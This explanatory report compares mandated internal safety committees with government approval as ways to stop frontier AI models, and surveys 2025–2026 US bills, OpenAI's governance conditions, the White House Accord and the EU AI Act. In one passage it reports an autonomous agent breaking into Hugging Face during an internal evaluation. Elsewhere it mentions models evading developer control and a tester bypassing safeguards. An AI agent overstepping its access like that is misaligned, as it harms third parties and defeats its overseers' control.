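# Mandated Internal Safety Committees and Government Approval of Frontier AI Models

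## Internal safety committees, government approval and the question between them

An AI developer's management or board of directors can block the release of a new, more capable model. A government that does not want to leave the decision to them can require every developer to set up an independent committee inside the company to review its safety decisions, or it can forbid the release until a public regulator gives permission. Some proposals combine the two. The United States had not yet decided at the beginning of December 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals before Congress. One was still a discussion draft, and none had become law.

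### What counts as a frontier model

The dispute concerns *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one that learns from very broad data and adapts to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control.

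The definition says "could" because much of the checking has to happen before anyone knows whether a dangerous capability is there. But it is hard to write into a statute, and Anderljung and colleagues concede that their wording is not precise enough for a regulator. Legislators therefore rely on things they can measure, such as the computing power used in training, the money spent and the developer's revenue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a draft federal bill. The framework behind it would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual revenue from AI exceeds $500 million or its annual research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would apply where the computing for training cost over $100 million and the operator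 earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). These measures only approximate danger, so a small company that reached the same capabilities cheaply, through better data or a cleverer method, would fall outside both.

### Four points at which someone could intervene

The earliest point to intervene is training, when a developer could be forbidden to begin a run or ordered to stop one halfway. Such a drastic step may be justified even before any customer has used the model, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and dangerous capabilities can appear without warning. Some developers' own rules accept that a model may need controls before release. OpenAI's policy, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces in part, requires safeguards during development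 for any model that reaches the "Critical" capability level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

The next point of intervention is *internal use*. The term can cover everything a developer does with a model before or without release, including training, but here it begins when staff start using the model for tests or the company's own tasks. An incident in July 2026 shows why internal use deserves separate treatment. An autonomous agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software, during an internal evaluation with an unreleased OpenAI model. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, two congressmen introduced the Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, however, the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. On that reading, either limit would have excluded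 the breach.

*Release* means making a model available to people outside the developer. A developer can let customers send questions to a model on its own servers, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to copy and run. It can also release a model with safeguards or only to selected users, so a refusal at this point may delay release or limit who gets access rather than prevent release entirely.

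The last point for intervention is after release, when someone could order the developer to restrict, withdraw or shut down the model. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. How effective such an order is depends on how the model was released. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMa model to researchers on application, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, according to Anderljung and colleagues. A shutdown order can stop a model running on the developer's own servers but cannot recall copies from other people's computers, so for models with public weights the decision before release is close to final.

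### The committee inside the developer

An *internal safety committee* is usually made up of independent directors, who sit on the company's board but do not work in its management. It reports to the full board. A company can also staff the committee with employees, but they are in a weaker position to object because they answer to the chief executive whose plans they review.

Lawmakers can choose who must sit on an internal safety committee. A legislative framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal would reserve seats on the boards of AI companies for a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. It would also give each company an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Seats on a safety committee could be reserved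 in the same way. That would change what "independent" means, since a retired executive from another industry may be independent of management without representing anybody outside the company.

The committee's powers matter more than its membership. If it can only *advise*, management hears its opinion and may release the model anyway. If it can *delay*, the release waits until the committee finishes its review or management fixes a fault. If it can *forbid*, nobody in the company may release the model against its vote. *Stop power* is the legal authority to delay, condition or forbid a model's training, internal use or release, so a committee that can only advise has none. A mandate's wording does not always make clear which powers the committee has. For instance, Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the board committee in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 as overseeing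 controls, receiving reports and ensuring that the company fixes problems. This role goes beyond advice but does not include an explicit veto.

Developers have already written stop conditions for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies, of which nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve also provide for their own revision, and Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy used in that comparison. A company can therefore remove the conditions it has set for itself. It cannot abolish a committee that the law requires, though it may still choose the members and decide what they get to see.

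Laws of this kind are a form of *management-based regulation*, which requires a firm to plan and run its own risk controls but leaves the content of those controls largely to the firm. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills before Congress, for taking this approach. The bill writes no detailed technical standards into law. Outside reviewers would instead assess whether each of the largest developers has a framework that is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk if properly followed.

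Before voting, a committee could read a *safety case*, a type of document used in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The reader is expected to presume the system unsafe until persuaded otherwise. In the paper's worked sketch, the developer has to show that the chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. It does so by arguing that the model lacks certain dangerous capabilities, and it attaches test results and experts' reports. The developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a decision-maker, which can be a board or a regulator, accepts or rejects it. Because the same document would serve either, the choice between a committee and a regulator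 need not change the technical work, only who makes the final decision.

### The government's powers, from notice to licence

The mildest requirement a government can impose is *notification*, under which the developer reports on the model and is then free to do as it likes. Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, a developer would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks "before or when" deploying it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A regulator could therefore learn of the model on the same day as customers.

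*Pre-release access* goes further by letting government staff test the model before the public gets it, though they cannot forbid the release. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the emerging American rules, mentions a voluntary framework for government evaluations of models' cyber capabilities. Testers may learn a great deal, but if they find something alarming, they can only try to persuade the developer or pass the finding to an authority with power to act on it.

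Under *pre-deployment approval*, the government has stop power because a model may not be released until a regulator permits it. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in December 2026, would work this way. Hashim and colleagues call it a licensing regime, and the two terms are often used interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish approval of a model from *licensing* of a developer, which may not operate at all without a public permit. Jayapal's framework would require both a federal charter for AI companies, renewable every ten years, and separate approval for each of their high-risk systems. Licensing lets a regulator examine a company's habits, staff and finances as well as its latest product, and losing a licence is a far more serious threat than a delayed launch. Anderljung and colleagues discuss licences for deployment and perhaps for development, but think they are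 warranted only for the riskiest activities and only where milder rules look inadequate.

A government can also let developers release models without permission but keep the power to block a particular one, an arrangement that does not fit neatly on this scale. The SAFE AI Act, another proposal before Congress, would give the Secretary of Commerce this power. Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to block a model, and Baker Botts reports that it could ask only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

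A power to block and a power to approve can both prevent a model's release, but they have different effects when the regulator does nothing. A backlog at an overworked office delays models that need approval, whereas it lets models through if the office only has the power to block them.

*External auditors* are private organisations outside the developer that check its models or safety procedures. Their role depends on who receives their reports. Auditors who report to the board committee inform its oversight of the company, while those who report to the government do part of a regulator's work. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes the second arrangement in the proposal that became the FRONTIER Act. The government would license private verifiers, who would report at least twice a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the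 federal body that evaluates AI models. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, it could not block the product itself, but a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to do so.

### Three positions and four tests

Some people see the mandated committee as a weaker *substitute* for approval. In their view, a government that is unwilling or unable to require permission requires a committee instead, and the public gets less protection than it thinks. Others see the committee as a *complement* to approval, because it catches problems early and up close, and a regulator can act if the committee misses them or gives in. A different objection is that the mandate *delegates public judgment*, because the public should decide how much danger it bears, and the law would leave that decision to directors whom no voter chose.

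These positions rest partly on values and partly on claims about how the two kinds of body behave. Four tests bear on the claims:

- **Expertise:** who understands the model well enough to judge it?
- **Speed:** who can reach a sound decision before the model, or a rival's, has moved on?
- **Accountability:** who has to answer to the public for the decision?
- **Capture:** which body is more likely to end up serving the industry it oversees, the failing that political scientists call *regulatory capture*?

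Any reviewer, public or private, can make a *mistaken release*, approving a model that should have been stopped, or a *mistaken stop*, blocking a model that should have been released. An accident may reveal a mistaken release, but a mistaken stop is much harder to see because nobody observes the good that the unreleased model would have done. A reviewer who fears blame therefore has a reason to prefer mistaken stops.

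Several kinds of evidence can help, though each has a gap. Researchers can use formal models to work out what would follow if reviewers differed in knowledge or motive, but not to establish whether real reviewers differ in that way. In an experiment, they can vary one feature of a review and observe the effect, usually on tasks much smaller than the release of a frontier model. Statistics on banks, medicines and factories come from real firms under real rules, but regulators in those fields had decades to learn what failure looks like. Case histories can show step by step how a check failed, but people mostly write them about disasters, so the checks that held go unrecorded. The record of AI developers and governments is directly relevant, but it is short, and much of it comes from voluntary arrangements that the parties could leave. Surveys measure what experts and citizens want, which bears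 more on accountability than on whether either arrangement works.

None of this compares the two arrangements directly for AI. A direct comparison would require one group of frontier developers under mandatory committees and a similar group under government approval, for long enough to count the harms in each. No government has set this up, and there are only a handful of such developers to divide. The harms are also rare. Baker Botts notes that, based on the incidents leading developers have disclosed, no AI model had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths by November 2026. A comparison would therefore have no catastrophes to count so far. Older industries have had the same difficulty. Safety cases have been in use for decades, but Buhl and colleagues still find little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners believe they do.

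## Who could stop a model under the laws, bills and agreements of 2025 and 2026

Since October 2025, attorneys general, legislators, the White House and developers have set out in writing who may hold back a frontier model and on what grounds. The clearest veto for an internal committee is in conditions that state attorneys general agreed with a single company. The most detailed US government power to stop a model is in a bill that Congress had not passed by December 2026. US state laws mostly require published plans, incident reports and audits, while the European Union can already order a model off its market.

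### The committee at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. To turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose alongside profit, it needed Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, not to object. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Jennings let the change go ahead in October 2025 on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, worked with her and made his own agreement with the company.

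One of the conditions lets the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board require OpenAI to make a model safer, "up to and including halting the release", even if the model is within the risk thresholds for release. The committee can therefore decide that the company's rules are too lax, rather than only check whether management followed them. The terms Jennings announced set no deadline for its review and do not require it to publish reasons. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, but the only halt specified in the terms is a halt to release, so its power at earlier stages is less clear.

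The committee's independence depends largely on its chair, who must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the company. The first chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The announced terms do not bar the other members from the company's board, so some could be directors of the business whose launches they review. However, the company's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security.

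OpenAI accepted these terms to avoid an objection, so it cannot drop them as easily as it could its own policy. But they apply to no other developer, and they give the attorney general only advance notice of significant changes in governance. The announced terms do not let her overrule the committee if it clears a dangerous model.

### The White House Accord and the European code

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence would give six companies a similar committee, but without the explicit veto. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor for dangerous capabilities and for a model's attempts to get into other computer systems. An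 internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor checks them again. The independent board committee oversees the team and the auditor.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review notes that the Accord contains no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and sets no qualifications for the auditor. The companies do not have to publish the audit reports. The Accord also does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, so the committee could postpone the release or merely ask management to investigate.

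On December 3 the administration and the companies set dates (CNA, 2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. Their commitment on the board is weaker. They "will aim" to have an independent committee meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance with the Accord, not to decide on a model. The companies also have until January 31 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls, so an auditor hired on time could spend the first month without a standard to test against or a committee to report to.

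The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary too, but following it is one way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. A company that declines to sign must still comply with the Act by other means. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to make a board committee or another suitable independent body responsible for overseeing severe risks. The developer itself must judge the risks acceptable before it goes ahead, and the code does not require the oversight body to have a veto.

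### Laws that rely on auditors

Several American states have passed laws on frontier developers. Crowell & Moring's summary lists requirements for plans, incident reports and, in Illinois (SB 315), safety audits. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, describes the Illinois law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as the start of a national consensus. Drawing on that consensus, it proposes that an independent firm check each year whether the developer has followed its own safety framework and whether its internal controls work. Such an audit can reveal that a developer failed to follow its framework, but it does not determine whether the developer may release a particular model.

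In California, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, and SB 813, from the same year, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify models. Certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits, but SB 813 would not have forbidden them to release uncertified models. In the autumn of 2026 California enacted laws that create a validation process for AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. State validation may make an auditor's warning harder to dismiss, but it does not in itself give the auditor authority to delay a launch.

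None of these state laws appears to require an independent committee that can stop a model. Neither Crowell & Moring nor OpenAI mentions such a requirement, though both only summarize the laws. SB 53 comes closest, because it requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework gives a committee a veto, releasing a model over that veto would break state law. But the developer decides whether to include the veto and can later remove it by publishing the change and a justification.

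OpenAI's proposal would go further than the state laws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to test the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff and equipment. It could recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed the deadline set by law for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would guard against a backlog, but an underfunded CAISI would let models through untested, and developers would have little reason to lobby for a larger CAISI budget.

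### Powers that governments already have

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, an enacted law, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026, and the EU's Court of Justice can review them. The Act sets no fixed period for the Commission's review and does not require developers to get its permission before releasing a model. The Commission can therefore use this power mainly after release, when others may already have copies of a model with public weights.

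In the United States, President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a system through which companies can voluntarily let officials examine models before release. The Commerce Department went much further, according to Representative Lieu's office, and used export-control law to restrict access to two Anthropic models with advanced hacking capabilities, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Congress did not design that law as a safety review for AI, but its use means that developers cannot assume the government needs a new law to act. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Trump has argued existing authorities are adequate.

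### An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill gives the Secretary of Commerce power to suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release without asking a judge first.

The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, where that help is not publicly available; by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or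 by evading its developer's or user's control.

The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present long before any harm is close. The Secretary could therefore argue that a model with a sufficiently dangerous capability already meets the test. A developer would reply that this reading gives the word "imminent" no effect, and a court would probably have to decide.

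The Secretary starts with a *provisional order*, based on a preliminary finding. Normally the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the model's outputs.

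The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model off the market longer, the Secretary must issue a *final order* with written findings of fact. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding. Violating either kind of order can cost $10 million a day, and wilful violation can bring up to ten years in prison.

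The Secretary's own department reviews the order first. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, hears the developer's objections. The Secretary must disclose the evidence and carries the burden of showing that it supports the order. A developer can go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., only after a final order, except on constitutional questions. The court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, but it does not make its own decision about whether the model is dangerous. A company could therefore lose six weeks to a mistaken order before any judge considers the evidence.

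Mistaken releases get less scrutiny. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" issue an order but does not have to, and outsiders have no procedure for challenging a decision not to act. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement. The bill requires that Congress be notified of every order within three days, but not of warnings the Secretary chooses to ignore.

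Many of the warnings would come from the licensed private verifiers that the largest developers would have to hire. This requirement would apply to any developer that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. In regular reports, the verifier would assess whether safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to inform the Secretary within 72 hours.

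If a verifier found the safeguards inadequate but did not find the danger imminent, the developer would have to respond within 14 days and publish a redacted version of the report. The bill does not itself require the developer to make the repairs the verifier recommends, although regulators could write rules that do.

A verifier has a commercial reason to please the company that hired it, but it could lose its licence for being too lenient. The government must revoke the licence if models that the verifier passed turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The bill protects verifiers from most lawsuits, so losing the licence is the main penalty they would face. The duty to hire a verifier begins at least a year after the government licenses the first one able to take on the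 work, but the emergency power has no such delay.

The FRONTIER Act would not require a board committee. A large developer would have to comply with its own published framework, as under SB 53, so the federal government could enforce a committee's veto only if the company had written that veto into the framework. The July text would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The ban would cover any state rule requiring a developer to get outside certification or approval, on grounds of catastrophic risk, before releasing a model. An outline that Trahan published on November 19 would instead keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

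### Other proposals to block, approve or ban models

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would need a judge's order to halt a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could halt the model first and defend the decision later. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the department, according to Baker Botts, which describes the text as an early, private draft. Going to court first protects a developer from a hasty or politically motivated official, but the model stays unrestricted until the judge rules.

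Anthropic's draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, which applies even to the president. That clause would probably prevent officials from using export controls to restrict a model if their reason was an imminent catastrophic risk.

In September 2026, Senate leaders also discussed letting the government block AI models. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, developers would have had a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could have blocked certain unsafe models, and developers could have challenged those decisions in federal court. Reuters added that the Commerce Secretary might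 demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test a product. The senators had published no text, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on September 29 that the talks had stalled.

A July 2026 legislative text from Senator Warner's office (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and enable testing before public release. It defines a frontier model by high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition would cover cheaply trained models that cost and revenue thresholds miss, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it.

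The proposals also differ on which department has, or could build, the necessary expertise. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft name Commerce, while the AI Kill Switch Act names Homeland Security. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Department of Energy run an evaluation programme.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act is the most straightforward proposal for pre-deployment approval. Representative Jayapal's framework combines approval with reserved board seats, so a director who lost an argument inside the company could still turn to a regulator.

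On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to permanently ban companies from developing or deploying "superintelligence". According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), they define it as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate humans. Under a ban, no one could approve such a system because its benefits outweighed its dangers, but someone would still have to decide which models the ban covers. The first half of the definition makes that hard, since a model can be better than people at mathematics but worse at running a business.

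### The texts side by side

In the table, "none reported" means that published accounts of a text do not mention such a provision.

| Text | Who can stop a model | Trigger | Time limits | Who reviews the decision | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's conditions (October 2025) | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The committee's own judgment | None reported | None reported | Commitments by OpenAI alone |
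| White House Accord | Board committee oversees; no explicit veto | Problem found by internal team or auditor | Committee to meet by January 31, 2027 | Nobody | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Risks that it judges unacceptable | No fixed period | European Commission, under the AI Act | Voluntary, but linked to a law |
| California SB 53 | The developer, or a committee if its framework provides for one | The developer's own thresholds | No fixed period | State attorney general can sue | In force |
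| Illinois SB 315 | None reported | Audit | None reported | None reported | Enacted |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2025 versions) | Nobody | None | None | State oversees certifiers and auditors | State enacted auditor-validation laws in autumn 2026 |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer; CAISI only recommends | Highly capable model | Legal deadline for CAISI; release allowed if it is late | Nobody; developer publishes findings and response | Company proposal |
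| June 2026 executive order | Nobody | Developer agrees to take part | None reported | None reported | In effect, voluntary for developers |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Where "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed period | EU Court of Justice | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Commerce hearing, then federal court | Bill |
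| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of mass harm from listed causes | 72 hours for evaluators' warnings | The judge decides before any stop | Private draft |
| Senate leaders' talks | Federal government | Model judged unsafe | Undecided | Federal court | Stalled; no text |
| Warner's Risk Board text | None reported | High performance at dangerous tasks | None reported | None reported | Proposal |
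| MONITOR Act | Public regulator | Release of a covered model | None reported | None reported | Bill |
| Jayapal's framework | Public regulator | High-risk system; charter renewal | Charter lasts ten years | None reported | Framework |
| Sanders–Casar plan | Nobody case by case; the law would ban the model | Model counts as superintelligence | Permanent | None reported | Announced in September |

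The federal bills have little time left, because members would have to reintroduce any unfinished bill after the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a combined package ready for a House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Cruz has since spoken of finding common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

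Democrats will control both houses from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is short of the 60 votes most bills need to get through the Senate, and much further from the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto. Reuters took Trump's September remarks as a sign that he would not sign new rules, so a veto is a real possibility. A federal power to stop a model therefore needs either his consent or many Republican votes, which favours a narrow emergency power over a general approval requirement. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

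### One model under four of the texts

Suppose that one of the largest developers builds a model that can find and exploit flaws in electricity grid software. The company's tests suggest that its safeguards block requests to do this, and its independent board committee clears the model for release in ten days. An outside tester then bypasses the safeguards and concludes that attackers could use the model to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The directors think the tester's method is unrealistic, and nobody yet knows who is right.

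Under the White House Accord, the tester, as the company's external auditor, would report to the same committee that cleared the model. Unless the directors changed their minds, the company could release the model on the tenth day without breaking the Accord. The tester would have no agency to appeal to, and a confidentiality clause might keep the tester's warning from the public.

OpenAI's blueprint would add a government evaluation, assuming CAISI was ready to carry it out. If CAISI agreed with the tester, it would recommend stronger safeguards. The company could still rely on its committee and release the model, but it would have to publish CAISI's finding and explain its response. Business customers might then stay away and investors might object, so publicity could stop a model even where the law would not. If CAISI was too busy to meet its deadline, the company could release the model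 before the public could read any government finding.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could stop the release. If the tester was the developer's licensed verifier and judged the catastrophic risk imminent, the warning would reach the Secretary within three days. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order before the tenth day, and the committee's clearance would have no legal effect on that order. If the tester was wrong, the company might have to wait up to 45 days to challenge the order in court. If the Secretary agreed with the directors, or did not want to offend the company, the release would go ahead. A tester without a verifier's licence would have no duty to refer the matter, and the Secretary would have less reason to listen.

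Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would get the warning just as quickly, but it would have about a week to persuade a judge. The committee's clearance would matter more than under the FRONTIER Act, because the company could offer it as evidence that independent directors had examined the danger. If the judge had not ruled by the tenth day, the company could release the model. The FRONTIER Act covers chemical weapons, but Baker Botts does not list them among the grounds in Anthropic's draft. If the tester had instead found that the model could help someone make a nerve agent, the department would therefore have no case to bring under the draft.

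## The arguments: substitute, complement or delegation

In the power-grid example, the directors and the outside tester disagreed about a danger that neither could prove or rule out, and each text gave someone the final decision. The argument for letting the committee decide is based mainly on what developers know, while the argument for letting a public official decide is based on what developers stand to gain and whether the people at risk have consented.

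### The case for a committee in place of approval

People who want a committee instead of a regulator argue that a government gets more safety by making developers manage their own risks than by judging each model. A developer's staff chose the training data, watched the model's abilities change, and know which tests they ran and skipped, while a regulator sees only what the developer sends. Rules also take months or years to write, and by then developers may be training their models differently.

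*Management-based regulation* offers a theoretical basis for this conclusion. A government can prescribe a method, such as a particular safety valve, if firms are alike and officials know what works. It can set a target, such as a limit on emissions, if an inspector can measure the result. If firms differ too much for a common method and the harm is too hard to measure, it can still require each firm to plan its own controls. Food-safety law does this by making factories identify the points where contamination could enter. Frontier AI seems to need the same approach, since nobody can measure a model's chance of contributing to an epidemic the way an inspector can measure emissions.

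Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend this approach for AI. They think rules as fixed as a roadside guardrail are unrealistic for AI. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese, a law professor, had already stressed how much AI systems differ. A leash leaves room to move, but Coglianese and Crum add that it protects other people only while someone holds it firmly, so they are not arguing for leaving developers alone. A committee could provide this oversight, but so could a regulator who reads the developer's plans and punishes it for ignoring them.

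*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a law should apply to companies rather than to models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. That same month OpenAI released o1, which performs better when it has more computing time to work through a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

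Some dangers also come from the company rather than from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable autonomous one with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker one that has such knowledge. An office that approved models one at a time might pass both and miss what they could do together. It would also miss a developer's failure to guard a valuable algorithm or vet its staff. They compare developers to banks, where a failure in procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it ships because of something its maker does.

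This is a good argument against relying on approval of individual models, but it is not a reason to prefer a committee to a regulator. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the law should require, from disclosure to the licences and constant inspection that nuclear plants face. A government could therefore accept their whole argument and license the developers. The closest they come to a safety committee is a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board.

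The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more sympathetic to the private arrangement. It praises the White House Accord for combining a board committee with an auditor that the company chooses and the government does not license. Specialists would examine the company's procedures before any harm occurs, and the company could adapt its controls as its models changed. Because the companies made their promises in public, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish one that broke them. After a disaster, the audits would help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident.

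Cato also recognizes that a new developer could decline to sign. A legal mandate would fix that, but someone would have to define an adequate committee and audit, and the definition could grow into the kind of prescriptive rule Cato wants to avoid.

The best reply is that the developer does know most about the model, but this doesn't settle who should decide. A defendant usually knows better than the jury whether he committed the crime, yet the jury decides the verdict. A law can make a company hand over its test results more easily than it can make the company indifferent to the revenue from a launch. Independent directors also know less about the model than the argument suggests. A retired executive on the committee did not train the model and learns about it from the staff, much as a regulator would, though the committee can ask questions more often and with fewer lawyers involved.

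### The case for a public decision

Suppose a release would earn a company $5 billion but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected cost is $10 billion, so the release is a net loss for the world unless other people gain more than $5 billion from it. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, that is the most it can lose, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. A well-informed and honest board acting for its shareholders would therefore approve the release. The threat of lawsuits would not change the decision, because no court can collect $10 trillion from a company worth a tenth of that.

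Independent directors help with this problem only if they have to consider losses to people outside the company. OpenAI's conditions are meant to ensure this by requiring its directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. A mandate that made directors independent of management but still answerable to shareholders would not require them to consider those losses.

On September 16, 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations, ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders. They wanted mandatory independent audits, and they wanted any federal law to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. They cited the summer's incidents with AI agents and past experience with technology companies that had set their own safety rules.

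But the letter's signatories do not ask for licences or for approval before release. A committee could be consistent with the letter only if it had to apply a public standard, rather than the company's own, and auditors checked the result. The signatories object mainly to companies deciding how much safety is enough, which is a separate question from who checks a given model.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for going further. They thought voluntary standards and certification were a useful start but probably not enough. Fines come only after a violation, while a licence lets the government act before the harm. They also pointed out that American law already controls some dangerous research before there is a product to sell. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins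 must register with the government.

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, described how licences could apply at each stage from the data centre to the customer. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the computers, and OpenAI would need one to train a model on them and another to offer the model to the public. A single licence at the end would come too late if a foreign government had stolen the model during training.

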